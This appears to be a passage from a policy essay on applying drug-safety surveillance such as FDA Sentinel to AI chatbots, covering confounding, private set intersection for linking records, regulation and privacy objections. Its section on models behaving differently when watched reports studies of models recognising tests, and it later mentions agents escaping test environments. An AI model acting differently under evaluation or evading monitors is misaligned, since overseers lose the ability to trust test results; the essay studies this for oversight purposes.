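Existing evidence on psychiatric harm from chatbots is closer to the last row of the table. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, or from their families and friends. Many described delusions that the chatbot had seemed to confirm. The accounts show what such a harm can look like, but they can't show how common it is because the participants chose to come forward. The paper calls for surveillance that follows people over time.

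### How a harmless chatbot could produce the same excess

An excess in the linked records could also come from confounding, if people who are already unwell are more likely to use the chatbot. Suppose 10% of the general population has recently been depressed, compared with 30% of the chatbot's users, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone:

| | General population | Chatbot users | Monthly risk per 100,000 | Cases among 10 million users |
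| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent depression | 10% | 30% | 5.5 | 165 |
| No recent depression | 90% | 70% | 0.5 | 35 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 200 |

The average risk in the general population is 1 in 100,000 (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1), so researchers would again expect 100 cases and find 200, but this time the whole excess would come from who uses the product.

The invented 30% may not be far-fetched. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to language models for mental health. Many of these users will not be ill, but a chatbot used for emotional support probably attracts more distressed users than software such as a spreadsheet does.

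Adjusting for diagnosed depression would remove the excess in the table, but undiagnosed depression could still distort the result. Comparing the chatbot's users with users of a similar chatbot, as an active comparator, could reduce that problem. Comparing people with themselves, before and after they start using the chatbot, is riskier, because an emerging crisis may be why they started.

AI developers, unlike those who run Sentinel, can release a new product to a random half of their users first. In the original example, 5 million people with the new model would have 100 emergencies in a month and 5 million with the old one would have 50. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in 10,000 trials, and random assignment would make the two groups alike in depression and everything else. The trial would show only whether the new model was worse than the old one. It would need ethical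 oversight, and researchers would still have to find out who had an emergency.

### Connecting chatbot use to medical records

Sentinel sends its programs to each data partner separately. If researchers did the same with an AI developer and an insurer, they could count users at the developer and emergencies at the insurer, but not the users who had emergencies.

A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could help. The developer and the insurer each use their own secret key to turn their customers' identifiers into codes. They exchange the codes, and each applies its key to the codes it receives. Applying the two keys in either order gives the same result, so a person on both lists ends up with the same final code. Some versions reveal only the number of matches.

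That number alone would not be enough to correct for confounding. The insurer could group its members by past depression, for example, and submit two lists for each group, one of everyone in the group and one of those who had an emergency. The matches would give the emergency rate among chatbot users in each group. Researchers would need to suppress very small counts, since a single match in a small group could expose someone.

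A harder problem is recognising the same person in both sets of records. A chatbot account may have only an email address, which may differ from the one the insurer has. If the match misses many users, those users will end up in the comparison group and make a real harm look smaller.

Still, Sentinel has experience linking records across organisations, and its partners are adding data on roughly two in five Americans. If the 10 million users were typical Americans and every match succeeded, linked records would cover about 4 million of them. Those records would show 80 cases instead of the expected 40, a difference that would be very hard to attribute to chance.

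ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, may be an easier place to start. It can draw on users' medical records, so for people who connect theirs, OpenAI may already have both the conversations and some of the outcomes. But these users are unlikely to be typical, and OpenAI would be studying its own product.

### What would the records show?

Developers would need a common table for exposure, perhaps with one row per user per day that gives the model version, the time spent and the type of use. The nearest existing effort is in medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* describes a registry planned by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which health systems would share results on agreed measures. The registry would cover how well medical AI performs, but not what happens to people who use chatbots at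 home.

The outcomes are harder to standardise because many never enter a record. The people in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* often described hospital admission, job loss, financial loss, isolation and relationship breakdown. Insurers have bills for hospital admissions. Tax or unemployment records might show a job loss but not the reason for it, and no database records isolation.

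Chat logs don't fill this gap, since they seldom record what happens to users later. The length of the risk window also matters. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that clinicians have seen a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A window of several weeks would suit that pattern but miss slower effects, such as a gradual loss of friends.

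### Who would run it, and who could order a study?

The insurers in Sentinel don't make the drugs they have data on, so they have no sales to protect when a study finds a harm. In AI, the companies that have the exposure data also sell the product. Parikh and colleagues see this as an important difference from drug safety and want laws requiring data-sharing and independent audits.

An outside operator would need money and skilled staff. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that most researchers able to evaluate the leading AI systems work for the companies that build them. Industry funding could pay for outside researchers, but the AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) warns that a regulator's funding can make it beholden to industry. Sentinel faces the same risk because drug companies' fees pay for part of it. A compulsory fee paid to a public body seems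 safer than letting each developer hire its own evaluator.

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet leading AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Such a regulator might be suited to running a Sentinel-like system for AI, but checking a model's safety differs from tracking what happens to its users.

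Section 522 of the main US law on food, drugs and medical devices lets the FDA make a manufacturer collect and analyse data on a medical device after it goes on sale, according to Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025). This power mostly doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, even though many people use them for health. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder.

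Current reporting laws require AI companies to disclose certain incidents, but not to find out whether their users fall ill more often than other people. A power more like the FDA's over drugs would let a regulator order a study when existing records could not settle a serious suspicion. Even that might not be enough, because companies may not complete the studies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

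### A product that keeps changing

A tablet approved in 2016 contains the same active ingredient today, but a developer may replace a chatbot's model within weeks. Sentinel's demonstration studies took about six months from protocol to report, so a similar study of a chatbot might describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Combining versions to get more data could hide the harm. Suppose a developer releases four models in a year, each in use for three months, and only one of them doubles the risk. The 10 million users would have 1,500 emergencies over the year instead of the expected 1,200, a ratio of only 1.25, and the combined figures wouldn't show which model was responsible.

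Carpenter and Ezell raise this as a general problem for AI regulation. Regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but AI systems vary too much for findings about one to apply automatically to another. Other companies can also modify a model or connect it to new tools, which may change its risks. Recording the exact version and setup for each use would help. Similarly, the FDA already requires unique identifiers for medical devices.

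The changes can also help researchers. If emergencies rise soon after an update and fall when the company reverses it, the timing is evidence that the update caused the rise. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in safety filters and regulations in the same way. The evidence would be stronger if different groups of users got the update on different dates, since a single date might coincide with something else, such as the start of the school year.

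The variety of chatbot uses can also hide a harm. A model might triple the risk of a psychiatric emergency, but only for the 2% of users who treat it as a companion. If those users start with the average risk, they would have six emergencies a month instead of two. The total among all 10 million users would rise from 100 to 104, far too little to notice. A study of companion users alone would have a much better chance of detecting the harm, although it might still need several months of data. Researchers would therefore need to know what people use the chatbot for, which is some of the most private information in the logs.

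### Harm to people who never used it

People harmed by a drug have usually taken it, but AI can harm people who have never opened a chatbot. A criminal might use one to write a convincing scam, or an employer's software might unfairly reject a job application. Parikh and colleagues call this kind of exposure "ambient", a term from research on air pollution.

Ambient exposure can make a comparison of users with non-users misleading. Suppose a harm would affect 10 people per million without AI, but AI raises the rate to 20 among users and 15 among everyone else. A study comparing the two groups would find a ratio of 1.33, although AI has doubled the users' risk. It would also miss the harm to non-users, because their rate is the baseline.

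Comparing whole places or periods would avoid some of this error. If one state restricted a type of AI system and a similar state did not, researchers could compare scams or rejected applications in both. But with only a few states to compare, other explanations would be hard to rule out.

### A model that behaves differently when watched

Unlike a drug, which has the same chemical effect whether or not anyone is studying it, an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their main measure was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

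Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests, but not whether models behave differently when they do. The evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, and a 2026 study that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. An outside evaluator has already declined to issue a safety assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

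If a model recognises even occasionally that it is being tested, the results could be much less reassuring. Suppose evaluators run 30,000 tests and see no dangerous behaviour. By the rule of three, the highest risk compatible with that result is about 1 in 10,000. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, only 3,000 would be informative, and the true limit would be 1 in 1,000. Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model might behave badly in a test it recognises as a simulation without real consequences.

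Monitoring real use avoids some of this problem. If a chatbot harms its users, hospitals will bill for treating them whether or not the model detected a monitor, which is a good reason to collect outcomes from a source the model can't influence. Scanning conversations or an agent's logs offers less protection, since a model that recognised the scan might avoid behaviour that would trigger an alarm.

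### When the first case is the disaster

Sentinel detects harms only after they have happened. A TreeScan alert may require a dozen cases, which is tolerable if the harm is a treatable rash and the study prevents thousands more cases. If an AI model helped someone cause an epidemic or disabled a power grid, the first case could be a catastrophe, and this kind of monitoring would detect it too late to prevent it.

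Years without a disaster don't show that the risk of one is low. If the yearly risk is p and stays the same, the chance of three years without a disaster is (1 − p)³. That chance falls to 5% when p is 63%, so by that threshold three safe years are compatible with any yearly risk up to 63%. After ten safe years, the limit is 26%. The actual risk may be much lower than these limits.

The statistics also usually treat cases as independent, meaning that one person's reaction to a drug doesn't affect another's. But copies of one AI model may fail together. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) warns that when many products depend on the same model, a single fault could have catastrophic consequences across all of them.

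Carpenter and Ezell add that people tend to assume the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. Drug regulators have decades of experience with liver damage and know what to look for, but an AI system might cause a harm that nobody has named or given a diagnosis code.

Counting near misses could give some warning. An agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage is a bit like an abnormal liver test in a drug trial. Doctors can judge what an abnormal test means because they have seen enough cases of liver failure, but nobody knows how many harmless escapes to expect before a disastrous one. For severe and sudden harms, testing before release and controls that can stop a model in time matter more than a better count of past cases.

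### Who wants medicine-style monitoring?

*Safe before sale*, which drew on interviews with 20 experts, was an early and detailed proposal to adapt the FDA's methods to AI. It recommended an approval process before release. After release, companies would have to disclose incidents and near misses, an ombudsman would take complaints, and regulators could require developers to produce evidence.

Stein and colleagues want governments to monitor AI models after release by connecting data on where companies install them, how people use them and what harms follow. They suggest that governments first request information such as the number of users, usage by industry and region, and anonymised chat logs from people who consent. They cite the FDA's monitoring of drugs as a precedent. Their proposal is similar in aim to Sentinel, but they don't explain how to match a user to a hospital bill.

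More recent proposals often concentrate on reports. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends a system for reporting failures and harms after release. For chatbots that give health advice, *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* proposes targeted surveillance for harms across a population as well as reports. Parikh and colleagues want registries of AI exposure, modelled on drug-safety networks. They also sketch a study that would record chatbot use for 12 months among teenagers with no history of depression and check whether heavier users are more likely to become depressed.

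An independent commission has produced 44 recommendations on medical AI for Britain's medicines regulator, including continuous monitoring after approval, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Researchers call applying drug-safety methods to AI "algorithmovigilance", but a guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) argues that many organisations still lack a practical way to do it.

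### The objections

Privacy is probably the most serious objection to a system like Sentinel for chatbots. People tell chatbots things they would not tell an insurer, and linking their conversations to their insurance records could expose both. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, support monitoring but warn that government scanning of conversations would limit political freedom, especially under an increasingly authoritarian government. They compare extreme forms of such scanning to the heavily criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages.

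Encrypted matching addresses part of this objection, because a study of emergencies needs dates of use and counts of matches, not the text of conversations. A future government could still use the same infrastructure for something else. Asking for consent would be fairer, but people who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their proposal for donated chat logs.

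Companies have commercial objections too. Usage figures by industry could show competitors where to expand, and published details of misuse could help attackers. Stein and colleagues also note that a duty to report misuse might give companies a reason to look less hard for it. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would reduce the first two problems but make the results harder for outsiders to check.

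The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that FDA-style rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, and suggests lighter rules for companies with few users. Lighter rules for these companies fit active surveillance well, because a product with 5,000 users would supply too little data to detect a rare harm.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's approach fits AI without major changes. They mainly criticize approval before release, which works only if regulators can define a product, test it and stop unapproved versions. Some of their objections don't apply to a monitoring system, because it doesn't need the power to block a release, but others still do, particularly the difficulty of combining data on systems that keep changing.

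Even within medicine, some experts object to extending existing rules to AI. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that AI models built and used in academic medical centres need their own framework and should not be regulated as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

The FDA's record with devices is another reason for caution. STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a 2024 government audit in which the agency recognised that its monitoring of products on the market was inadequate. A researcher told STAT that the infrastructure for monitoring medical AI was "woefully insufficient". Sentinel's methods were designed mainly for drugs, and the FDA has not yet shown that it can monitor AI well even in hospitals, where the patients, the products and many of the outcomes are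 already recorded.
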